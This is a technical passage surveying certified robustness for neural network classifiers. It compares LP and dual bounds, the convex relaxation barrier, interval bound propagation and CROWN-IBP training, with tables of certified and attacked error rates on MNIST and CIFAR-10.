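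A cascade can also be sound if its networks are robust at twice the radius. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) analyses an abstaining cascade of this kind. The box of radius 2ε around x contains the box of radius ε around every allowed x′, so a network that gives one label throughout the larger box never has to abstain at any of these x′. In the example, A meets this condition at x = 2.5 but not at x = 1.5.

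Suppose each new network is robust in this sense on a share β of the examples left over from earlier rounds, and misclassifies at most a share e of them without any attack. After T rounds, Blum and colleagues bound the error under attack by

e/β + (1 − β)ᵀ,

where T in the last term is an exponent. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.005, 30 networks bring this below 10%. The first term covers cases in which a network certifies a wrong label before the right network has its turn. Robustness at radius ε alone isn't enough, because Blum and colleagues construct a problem where a learner can achieve it on half the examples but no learner can get the error under attack below 50%. Mangal and colleagues group this cascade with the unsound ones, but their counterexample does not contradict the theorem, which assumes the larger radius.

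The theorem is hard to apply to the 2018 networks because their clean errors on CIFAR-10 are above 30%, while this calculation uses half a percent. The theorem also assumes an exact test for whether a network's label is constant over a box, and the fixed-slope bound can fail on a small box after succeeding on a larger one that contains it. For example, let the margin be max(0, x) − x/2 + 0.05. Over [−1, 1] (radius 1 around 0), the lower slope is ½, the terms in x cancel, and J = 0.05, so the bound succeeds. Over [−0.25, 0.75] (radius ½ around 0.25), the slope is ¾ and J = 0.05 − 0.0625, which is negative, so the bound fails. Interval bounds avoid this problem because shrinking the box never widens an interval.

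A more direct solution is to certify the choice of network as well. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes ACE, an architecture from Müller and colleagues (2021) in which a selection model sends each input either to a network with high certified accuracy or to one with high clean accuracy. If the selection provably stays the same over the whole box, a proof for the selected network also holds for the combined system.

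## How far the bound falls short of the linear program and of the truth

A high certified error can mean that the network is vulnerable or that the bound is too loose to prove it safe. For example, 171 test images remained undecided for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how far the dual network's value lies below the true minimum margin.

### Three sources of looseness

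Wong and Kolter's method makes three simplifications that can each lower the bound. It replaces every unstable ReLU with a triangle. It computes the hidden units' limits ℓ and u with fixed slopes, which makes some triangles larger than necessary. It also fixes the slopes in the backward pass from the output instead of optimizing them.

Salman and colleagues compared methods that give up these shortcuts one at a time:

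| Method | Hidden limits ℓ and u | Bound on the margin | Remaining looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-GREEDY | Algorithm 1 | fixed slopes | slopes, limits, triangles |
| LP-LAST | Algorithm 1 | exact linear program | limits, triangles |
| LP-ALL | exact linear programs | exact linear program | triangles |
| Mixed integer solver | any valid limits | true minimum | none |

LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's method. With limits from Algorithm 1, using the best slopes in the final pass gives the LP bound, so LP-LAST improves on LP-GREEDY by exactly as much as using those slopes would. In the three-unit network from earlier, the fixed slopes and the triangles each cause half of the gap. The limits cause none of it because they are exact in a first hidden layer.

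LP-ALL takes far too much computation for routine use. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network of 10,000 units needs roughly 100,000 linear programs for ten images. At ten seconds per program, one machine would take about 11 days. The programs for one layer can run in parallel, but those for the next layer depend on the results. In total, the researchers solved around 100 million programs, using more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

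The experiments compared networks trained in the ordinary way, adversarially against PGD, and on the dual bound. One measured certified error on MNIST, and another measured the largest perturbation for which robustness could be proved, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Certified error with exact linear programs

Most of the networks in the first experiment had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Salman and colleagues gave the mixed integer solver a time limit of one hour. Where it ran out of time, they know the true error only as a range:

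| Training | ε | Clean error | True error | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Against PGD | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against PGD | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
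| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the dual bound | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| On the dual bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| On the dual bound | 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, exact linear programs reduce certified error by 9.75 percentage points. The true error is at least another 27 points lower, and the triangles account for that difference. Better slopes and limits therefore remove only 18% to 26% of the gap between certified and true error. At the two smaller values of ε, they remove 36% to 45%, probably because narrower intervals make the triangles smaller.

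The dual-trained networks mostly show the opposite pattern. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL comes within 0.32 points of the true error, while LP-GREEDY is 7 points too high, so nearly all of the gap comes from the slopes and limits rather than the triangles. The triangles cause most of the gap only at ε = 0.1, where the whole gap is less than 4 points. Salman and colleagues consider the extra precision at large ε less useful because the network at ε = 0.3 already misclassifies 39% of the unaltered digits.

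The comparison may overstate how much the triangles worsen the results. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the source of the exact solver, keeps every perturbed pixel between 0 and 1, the range of valid images. Salman and colleagues define their linear program over the full box, where a black pixel can also go below 0. If they left the solver's restriction in place, the solver searched a smaller set of inputs than LP-ALL did, and part of the difference between their results comes from that restriction rather than the triangles. The effect is at most 0.32 points for the dual-trained network at ε = 0.3, but it could be larger for the other networks.

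The experiment also included a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units. At ε = 0.1, its certified error was 67.50% with LP-GREEDY and 60.14% with LP-ALL, and its true error was between 14.36% and 30.81%. The limits in a first hidden layer are exact, so the fixed slopes alone account for the 7.36-point difference between LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL.

(Salman and colleagues list this network as PGD-trained. However, its clean error of 4.18% and the upper figure of 30.81% match the network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained on their semidefinite bound, so the label is probably wrong. If it is the same network, it is unclear why Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a certified error of 99% with Wong and Kolter's bound.)

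### The largest provable perturbation

In the second experiment, a binary search found the largest ε at which each method could prove an image safe. Another search found the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two. These are averages over ten MNIST images, in thousandths of the range from black to white:

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD succeeds |
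|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| Small convolutional | Against PGD | 73.4 | 77.1 | 85.9 | 155.2 |
| Small convolutional | On the dual bound | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |
| 2 layers of 100 | Ordinary | 14.2 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 28.1 |
| 2 layers of 100 | Against PGD | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 81.2 |
| 2 layers of 100 | On the dual bound | 81.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 118.1 |
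| 9 layers of 100 | Ordinary | 11.4 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 31.4 |
| 9 layers of 100 | Against PGD | 19.4 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 94.6 |
| 9 layers of 100 | On the dual bound | 68.3 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 103.9 |

Even with LP-ALL, a large part of the gap remains. On the MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the PGD attack needs a perturbation about 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one LP-ALL can prove safe. For the dual-trained networks in the table, the ratio is about 1.4. Some of this gap may come from the attack, because PGD does not always find the nearest adversarial example.

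Better hidden limits help most in deep networks, where errors compound from layer to layer. In the PGD-trained network with nine layers of 100 units, the best slopes in the final pass add 1.7 thousandths, and exact limits add another 4.3. In a network with nine layers of 500 units, they add 1.2 and 6.5. With two layers of 100 units, exact limits add nothing measurable after PGD training. The certified-error table uses the same two-layer architecture, so most of the 9.75 points there probably come from the slopes.

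These comparisons are rough. They use only ten images, and to save time, Salman and colleagues stopped the searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL at a tolerance of 5% of the LP-GREEDY value. Many of the improvements in the table are almost exactly 5%. For one randomly initialised network, the average for LP-LAST (8.5 thousandths) was below the average for LP-GREEDY (8.9 thousandths), which would be impossible with an exact search.

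On CIFAR-10, training on the dual bound did not consistently tighten the bound. For two of the four architectures, the median gap between LP-GREEDY and the attack was larger after dual training than after PGD training. For the small convolutional network, the median gap was 53% of the attack's ε after dual training and 35% after PGD training.

A possible reason is that the search goes well beyond the ε used in training. The dual-trained networks had learned to make the bound tight at 8/255, or 0.031. On the small one, LP-GREEDY certified perturbations of 0.067 on average, more than twice that size, and training did not encourage a tight bound at such sizes.

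### Why a better dual solver does not cross the barrier

Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original problem gives the same best bound as the linear program with the triangles, if both use the same ℓ and u. This holds even though the dual of the original problem keeps the ReLUs exact instead of replacing them with triangles, and puts multipliers only on the equations that link the layers.

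The reason is that the multipliers split the problem into a separate piece for each unit. In the notation of the dual network, an unstable unit contributes

the minimum of νẑ − ν̂·max(0, ẑ) over ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u.

This is the minimum of the linear function νẑ − ν̂z over the ReLU's bent line. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and the convex hull of the bent line is the triangle. The exact ReLU and its relaxation therefore contribute the same value for every choice of multipliers, so the two duals have the same optimum, which equals the LP bound by strong duality.

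The two-unit network from the first section shows what goes wrong. Its margin is ¼ + s − t, and both units have the pre-activation x, with |x| ≤ ε. Give each unit its own copy of x, called ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, and link the copies to x by adding a(x − ẑ₁) + a(ẑ₂ − x) to the margin. This sum is zero in the real network. The terms in x cancel and leave

¼ + [max(0, ẑ₁) − aẑ₁] + [aẑ₂ − max(0, ẑ₂)].

Each bracket can now be minimized separately. For a between 0 and 1, the first is never below 0, while the second can fall to −aε or −(1 − a)ε, whichever is lower. The best choice is a = ½, which gives a bound of ¼ − ε/2. Using different multipliers for the two links does not improve it. This bound equals the LP bound, even though the calculation uses exact ReLUs. It falls short of the true margin, ¼, only because the calculation allows ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ to differ.

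Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Their theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and step functions, polynomials, and max pooling over non-overlapping windows. It requires that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer share an input. They credit the ReLU case to Dvijotham and colleagues.

The barrier also applies to methods that optimise the slopes for the hidden limits together with those for the output. Such a method can give a tighter bound than a linear program with loose, fixed limits, but it cannot improve on LP-ALL, because LP-ALL already uses the tightest limits that the triangles can provide and tighter limits never weaken the program. To improve on the LP-ALL values in the tables, a verifier must change the relaxation or split the problem into cases.

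### The evidence for tightness after training

Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for their own MNIST network and plotted its optimum beside the dual network's value. The two were extremely close after robust training, but much further apart for a randomly initialised network and for one with ordinary training.

Both numbers in this comparison come from the triangle relaxation, so it tests the fixed slopes and says nothing about the triangles. Attacks provide a broader check. The true error lies between the error under attack and the certified error, so the difference between the two limits the looseness from all three sources at once. For Wong and Kolter's robust networks in 2018, it was as follows:

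| Dataset | ε | Error under PGD | Certified error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.05 | 21.52% | 21.90% | 0.38 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 4.11% | 5.82% | 1.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 31.63% | 34.53% | 2.90 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 33.74% | 40.67% | 6.93 |

The bound is tightest on the HAR activity-recognition data, where the network has a single hidden layer and the limits are exact. Its tightness is least certain on SVHN, where either the bound is loose or PGD misses adversarial examples for up to 7% of the test images.

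Wong and Kolter also trained HAR networks at larger perturbations. Here they compared the certified error with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves every coordinate by ε in one step, in the direction that the gradient gives:

| ε | Certified error | Error under FGSM | Difference in points | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.80% | 22.20% | 0.60 | 9.20% |
| 0.1 | 37.09% | 36.62% | 0.47 | 15.74% |
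| 0.25 | 64.47% | 64.24% | 0.23 | 47.66% |
| 0.5 | 67.86% | 67.32% | 0.54 | 47.08% |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0 | 81.80% |

The difference never exceeds 0.6 points, even though FGSM is a crude attack. On an affine network, a single step of this kind would find the lowest margin over a rival, and the dual bound would be exact. The trained networks therefore seem to be nearly affine over most of the boxes.

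A tight bound does not make a network useful, though. At ε = 1 all three errors are 81.80%, as expected if the network gave every input the same class. In that case, the bound is exact because no perturbation can change the predicted class. At ε = 0.25 and 0.5, the networks misclassify nearly half of the unaltered examples.

### Exact answers for dual-trained networks

An exact solver can replace the lower bound on error from attacks and the upper bound from proofs with a single number. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports the first exact error for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. The solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the others safe.

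The classifier is very probably the dual-trained network with Wong and Kolter's architecture. The solver finished on every image for that network at this ε, and the figure lies between Wong and Kolter's 4.11% error under PGD and their certified error of 5.82%. If it is that network, then of the 171 images that PGD could not attack and the dual network could not certify, 27 have adversarial examples and the other 144 are safe. That would put the true error closer to the PGD error than to the certified error.

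Verifying this network required very little search. The solver first finds limits for the hidden units, starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for units that still look unstable. This stage took 3.44 seconds per image on average, while the main mixed integer problem took 0.08 seconds. The solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes in its search tree, with one linear program per node, and explored none for at least half of the images.

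The limits have to be specific to the image, because wider limits leave many more units unstable. When the same study computed limits to hold for every valid image instead of only within the small box, the average number of nodes rose to 650 and the solver timed out on 0.47% of the images.

In Salman and colleagues' experiments, whether the solver finished within the one-hour limit depended heavily on how the network was trained. It settled every image for the dual-trained networks, but left 18% of the test images undecided for the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, which has only 200 hidden units.

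### Why training closes the gap

As Raghunathan and colleagues noted, training on an upper bound favours networks on which the bound is tight. For the robust loss, one can see this by writing each rival's entry in −J as the sum of two quantities:

−J = −(true minimum margin) + (true minimum margin − J).

The training loss computed from the bound depends on both how badly an adversary can harm the network's predictions and how loose the bound is. Gradient descent can lower this loss by reducing either one, even when tightening the bound does not make the network any safer.

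The stable units that training produces remove looseness from all three sources, because they need no triangle or choice of slope and add no error to the limits of later layers. Wong and Kolter give the same explanation for the tight bound.

The weights can also adapt to the fixed slopes, because training evaluates J only at α = u/(u − ℓ) and so penalises networks in which those slopes are a poor choice. Even so, the two-layer network still loses almost 7 points at ε = 0.3 because of the fixed slopes and the limits they produce.

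Training on the dual bound improved the network's actual robustness as well as the bound. At ε = 0.1, the dual-trained two-layer network has a true error of 14.45%. The PGD-trained network of the same size has a true error of at least 16.25%, because adversarial examples are known for that share of the test images, although its clean error is slightly lower (3.33% compared with 4.09%). PGD training may produce many more robust predictions than LP-GREEDY can certify, but here it produced fewer than training on the dual bound did.

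Salman and colleagues accept that their barrier need not prevent certified training, since training can produce networks for which even a restricted relaxation gives accurate answers. The barrier matters more to someone who has to verify a network they cannot retrain.

### Methods beyond the triangle

A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing more than the ReLU alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The triangle, by contrast, allows the same range of outputs for all inputs with the same weighted sum.

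Take a unit z = max(0, x₁ + x₂) whose inputs both lie in [−1, 1]. The triangle's upper line is z ≤ 1 + ½(x₁ + x₂). At the point (1, −1) it allows z = 1, although the unit outputs 0. But (1, −1) is a corner of the square of possible inputs, and no average of other points in the square can produce it. The smallest convex set that contains the unit's graph must therefore be exact there. Its upper side consists of two inequalities:

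z ≤ 1 + x₁ and z ≤ 1 + x₂.

At (1, −1), the second inequality gives z ≤ 0. The triangle's upper line is the average of the two inequalities, so it is weaker than the two together.

The general formula has the same form. Suppose that all weights wᵢ are positive and that input i lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. (For a negative weight, exchange the two limits.) For a set I of inputs, let p(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and all others are at their upper limits. Choose I and one more input h so that p(I) ≥ 0 but moving h to its lower limit as well makes the pre-activation negative. Then

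z ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + p(I) · (x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h).

In the example, I = {1} and h = 2 give p(I) = 0, so z ≤ x₁ + 1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and the limits on the inputs, describe the smallest convex set exactly.

The advantage of a tighter relaxation over the triangle relaxation can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a ReLU is applied to the sum of n inputs, each in [−1, 1]. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of n/2, but the true output is 0.

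A unit with 100 inputs can also have up to about 5 × 10³⁰ inequalities, but a solver doesn't have to list them all. Given a candidate point, a procedure that takes time proportional to the number of inputs either confirms that the point satisfies every inequality or returns one that it violates. The solver adds that inequality and tries again.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built one verifier that solves linear programs in this way and a faster one, FastC2V, that uses the new inequalities in a backward pass. FastC2V does not solve a linear program for every unit, yet in their tests it outperformed the best possible method that relies on triangles alone.

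This relaxation still treats each unit separately. In the two-unit network, each ReLU has a single input, so the smallest convex set is the triangle and the bound stays at ¼ − ε/2. The relaxation does not account here for the fact that both units receive the same x.

Semidefinite relaxations can represent some relations between units in the same layer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced one for ReLU networks in 2018, separate from the method they used for training. They write each ReLU as the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0, then relax the products of variables. Salman and colleagues note that this relaxation is tighter than the triangle relaxation on some networks and looser on others, for example when a layer has only one unit.

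Branch and bound removes the relaxation error by dividing the problem into cases. In the two-unit network, one split on the sign of x is enough. If x ≥ 0, both outputs equal x, and if x < 0, both are 0. The margin is ¼ in either case, so the verifier proves the example safe for every ε. In larger networks, though, the number of cases can double with each split.

The leading verifiers combine such a search with optimised slopes. Their 2026 competition results show how many problems they solved, not how far their bounds were from the true minimum, so the results indicate only indirectly how much of the gap current verifiers close.

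## Why training with looser interval bounds did better

Within months of Wong and colleagues' 2018 paper, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained classifiers on interval bounds, which Wong and Kolter had thought too loose to be of much use. In most settings, these classifiers had lower certified errors than dual-trained networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, call this a paradox because a tighter bound proves more about a given network, so one would expect it to train more robust networks too.

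### Training on intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes interval bounds layer by layer. In training, its lower bounds on the margins replace J in the robust loss.

Gowal and colleagues needed some adjustments to make this work, including merging the last linear layer with the vector c before bounding the margin. Suppose the last hidden unit's output h lies between 0 and 1, the true class's score is 2h and the rival's is h. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 on the margin, but subtracting them first gives a margin of h, which is at least 0.

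They also mix the ordinary loss with the robust one:

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the interval bounds).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, typically to ½, while ε rises from zero. The final training ε may exceed the ε used in testing. Without the gradual rise in ε, no network learned anything on MNIST at ε = 0.4. The best accuracy was 11.35%, which a network can reach by labeling every digit a 1.

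### Results against the dual method

Training on a bound favours that bound in the test, so Gowal and colleagues evaluated all the networks with a mixed integer solver. When the solver ran out of time after ten minutes, they tried a linear program, and they counted an image as an error if that failed too. They trained the dual networks themselves, following Wong and colleagues' schedule:

| Dataset | ε | Dual-trained: clean error | Dual-trained: certified error | Interval-trained: clean error | Interval-trained: certified error |
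|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 3.22% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 18.10% | 37.96% | 14.82% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

The large differences all occur at large ε. On MNIST at 0.3, PGD finds adversarial examples for 26.16% of the test images on the dual-trained network, so the network itself is weak, and a better verifier could not bring its verified error below that figure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the dual-trained network misclassifies more unaltered images than the interval-trained network could misclassify under any attack of that size.

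At small ε, the dual method ties with intervals on CIFAR-10 (at 2/255) and nearly ties on SVHN, although its clean error is higher in both cases. Wong and colleagues' own ResNet has a certified error of 46.11% at 2/255, lower than that of either network in the table, and that figure comes from the dual bound without an exact solver.

The result at 8/255 needs a correction. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which has some of the same authors, reports that the interval-trained network there was trained with an extra loss from PGD attacks. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91%, which cuts the lead over the dual method from about 11 points to about 6.

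### Cheaper training and larger networks

On the small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured these times per epoch on one Titan Xp graphics card:

| Training | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 |
| On interval bounds | 3.5 |
| Against PGD, seven steps | 8.5 |
| On the dual bound, 50 random projections | 120 |

They used the savings to train larger networks for longer. Their largest network has 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, and they could not get the dual method to run on anything beyond their medium network of 47,000. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 3,200 epochs, in batches of 1,600 images, on 32 cores of Google's tensor processors. (A more modest run of 350 epochs in batches of 50 still reached 71.70% at 8/255.)

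They also certified a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 its certified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. Its clean error was 84.04%, so the result was notable mostly for its scale.

Network size explains only part of the lead. Gowal and colleagues report that interval training did significantly better even between networks of equal size, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They needed a larger network to compete there, so the ability to train large networks mattered most where the dual method was strongest.

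### CROWN-IBP

Interval bounds are extremely loose at the start of training, and training on them alone often diverges. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* introduced CROWN-IBP, which addresses this by using a linear bound while the intervals are still loose.

The linear bound comes from a backward pass with CROWN's slopes and takes ℓ and u from intervals, so the method avoids Algorithm 1, the demanding part of Wong and Kolter's. The training loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds on each margin:

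(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (bound from the backward pass).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the training loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss for any β from 0 to 1. In most experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training ends with interval bounds alone, but on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, β stays at 1 throughout.

These were the certified errors in 2019, each with the bound that its own method supplies. The dual column contains Wong and colleagues' published results for single networks:

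| Dataset | ε | Dual bound | Intervals | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 43.10% | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 46.11% | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 70.81% | 66.94% |

At ε = 2/255, the linear bound lowers the certified error by 9 points compared with intervals, and CROWN-IBP only just matches the dual method. So looser bounds don't always train better. Keeping a linear bound to the end of training helps at small ε, while at larger ε CROWN-IBP uses one only temporarily. In one test on a small MNIST network, CROWN-IBP also ran 8 times as fast as the dual method with 50 projections and used a quarter of the memory.

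### The loose bound becomes the tight one

The comparison of bounds on a fixed network changes once training has shaped the network. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* trained networks with four layers on intervals and then certified each of them in three ways:

| Dataset | ε | Interval bound | CROWN | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
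| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

On these networks, the "loose" interval bound is the tightest of the three and is usually close to the true value. For their best MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues got a verified error of 8.21% with intervals and 8.05% with the solver. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%. The interval bound therefore misses some of the network's robustness there, which is consistent with interval training's poor results at that ε.

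The dual bound's fixed slopes sometimes restrain weights that interval bounds do not. This makes it more plausible that the dual bound over-regularises the network by keeping its weights too small. That conjecture would otherwise be odd, because a tighter bound overestimates the adversary's effect less and should therefore restrain the weights less.

For example, intervals give the exact minimum of the sum B(r + s) in the three-unit network, which is 0 for every B > 0, but the fixed slopes give −Bε. Training on the dual bound for this sum therefore shrinks B unnecessarily, while training on the interval bound does not. For the full margin, B(r + s − t) + 0.75, both bounds are 0.75 − Bε, so training on either one shrinks B.

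Interval training also regularises. Gowal and colleagues found very sparse filters in their interval-trained networks and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, though dual training produced the sparsest filters. The clean errors in their comparison also fit the conjecture. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the dual-trained network misclassifies 13.52% of unaltered digits and the interval-trained network 1.66%. But a bad optimum would also raise the clean error, so these figures don't show whether the cause is over-regularisation or trouble with the optimisation.

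### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues look for the cause in how the bounds change as training changes the weights. They call a relaxation continuous if its output bounds are continuous functions of the weights. If a bound jumps, the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it, so a gradient descent step can move the weights to a much worse point.

Their example has an input x in [−1, 1] and a single weight w to train. The output is 1 + max(0, x + w), whose true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. Intervals give exactly 1. CROWN's rule sets the lower slope to 0 when w ≤ 0 and to 1 when w > 0, so its bound is 1 up to w = 0, then drops to 0 and climbs back as w. The fixed slope is (1 + w)/2, and the dual network's bound works out to

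1 + (1 + w)/2 · (w − 1) = (1 + w²)/2.

This is looser than the interval bound inside the range but has no jump.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the dual network's loss does not jump when a unit switches between stable and unstable, even though the rule for ν changes there. As ℓ rises to zero, the slope u/(u − ℓ) approaches 1, the slope of a unit that is always on. As u falls to zero, the slope approaches 0. The relaxation term goes to zero in both cases. The bound is therefore continuous, although the gradient can still change abruptly, as it does at w = −1 in the example.

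The switch does cause jumps in another relaxation, called hBox. It bounds an unstable unit by the flat lines 0 and u, as intervals do, but keeps the exact relation z = ẑ at units that are always on. One example is the difference between two identical units with pre-activation x + w. Just below w = 1, hBox gives a lower bound of almost −2 on this difference. At w = 1 both units become stable, so the two terms cancel and the bound jumps to 0. With the fixed slopes, the bound is −(1 − w²)/2, which reaches 0 smoothly.

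### Sensitivity to the weights

The dual network does badly on sensitivity, the other property that Jovanović and colleagues define. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, the output bounds can be written as ratios of polynomials in δ. A relaxation's sensitivity is the highest degree that can appear in those polynomials. A high degree allows the loss surface to have many bends, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local optimum.

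Interval bounds only add, scale and clip, so along this line they are piecewise linear and have a sensitivity of 1. The fixed slopes are fractions, because ℓ and u both change with δ. A unit in the second hidden layer adds up fractions from every unit in the first, and a common denominator multiplies their denominators together. Its own slope is then a fraction of these sums, and the degrees multiply again at the next layer. For H hidden layers of M units each, the result is

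2 · 3^(H−1) · M^H.

With two layers of 100 units, that is 60,000. For the CROWN-IBP bound it is 20,100, because ℓ and u come from intervals and stay linear in δ.

These numbers are worst cases. A polynomial of very high degree can be almost straight over the distance that one training step covers, and the calculation does not bound its coefficients. A simple surface does not always help training, either. In the example with one weight, the interval bound is flat for all w < 1, so gradient ascent has zero gradient there, while the dual bound's gradient at least moves the unit towards stability.

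Jovanović and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a randomly initialised network by adjusting its first-layer weights with gradient steps to raise the lower bound on one output. The dual bound was tighter than the interval bound at every point along the path, but the search using the dual bound got stuck at a low local maximum, and the search using the interval bound ended higher. In full training runs, the dual bound was already highly sensitive very early.

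### Testing the explanation

The main experiment trained the same architectures with five relaxations, so differences in network size play no part. MNIST used ε = 0.3, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 used 8/255. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so higher means tighter. The other results are certified errors, converted from accuracies:

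| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 13.2% | 26.0% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 16.3% | 43.0% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | no | no | 24.6% | 29.5% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Dual, fixed slopes | 3.00 | yes | no | 30.2% | 35.8% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
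| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 29.8% | 42.7% | 76.6% | out of memory |

Only intervals have both good properties, and they give the best result in every column here. On Fashion-MNIST, however, CROWN-IBP's bound did slightly better than intervals with the fully connected network (58.9% against 59.6%). Changing the initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and regularisation did not alter the conclusion.

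hBox provides the strongest evidence that optimisation matters. Its bounds are provably at least as tight as interval bounds on every network, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox than with intervals, yet training with hBox produces worse networks. This guarantee does not extend to the dual bound, which is looser than intervals on some networks.

However, the two properties do not explain how the other methods rank. CROWN-IBP's bound fails on both and the fixed-slope bound on only one, yet CROWN-IBP's bound has the lower certified error in every comparison. This may be because its degree is lower, in which case a yes-or-no label for sensitivity is too crude.

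Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps more directly by adding them to interval training. They widened the intervals before each ReLU by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed, and varied the number of jumps while keeping the average looseness roughly the same. With a maximum widening of 2, certified error rose from 21.7% with the fewest jumps to 88.7% with the most, when the network had learned nothing. With a maximum of 0.5, it stayed between about 17% and 18% regardless of the number of jumps. Jumps can therefore ruin training, but mainly when the bound is already loose. No experiment isolates the effect of sensitivity, the property that the dual bound lacks, as cleanly.

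Jovanović and colleagues also modified each relaxation to fix a bad property, but the fix usually spoiled another. For example, removing CROWN's switch between slopes introduced jumps elsewhere. No variant trained better than intervals. All of these tests used large perturbations, so they don't explain why linear bounds do well at 2/255.

If the shape of the loss explains why tight relaxations train worse, smoothing the loss should improve their results. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over Gaussian noise and reports that this makes certified training with tight relaxations possible. This supports the optimisation explanation better than another comparison of existing methods could, because it changes the loss surface while keeping the relaxation the same.

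### Certified training in 2026

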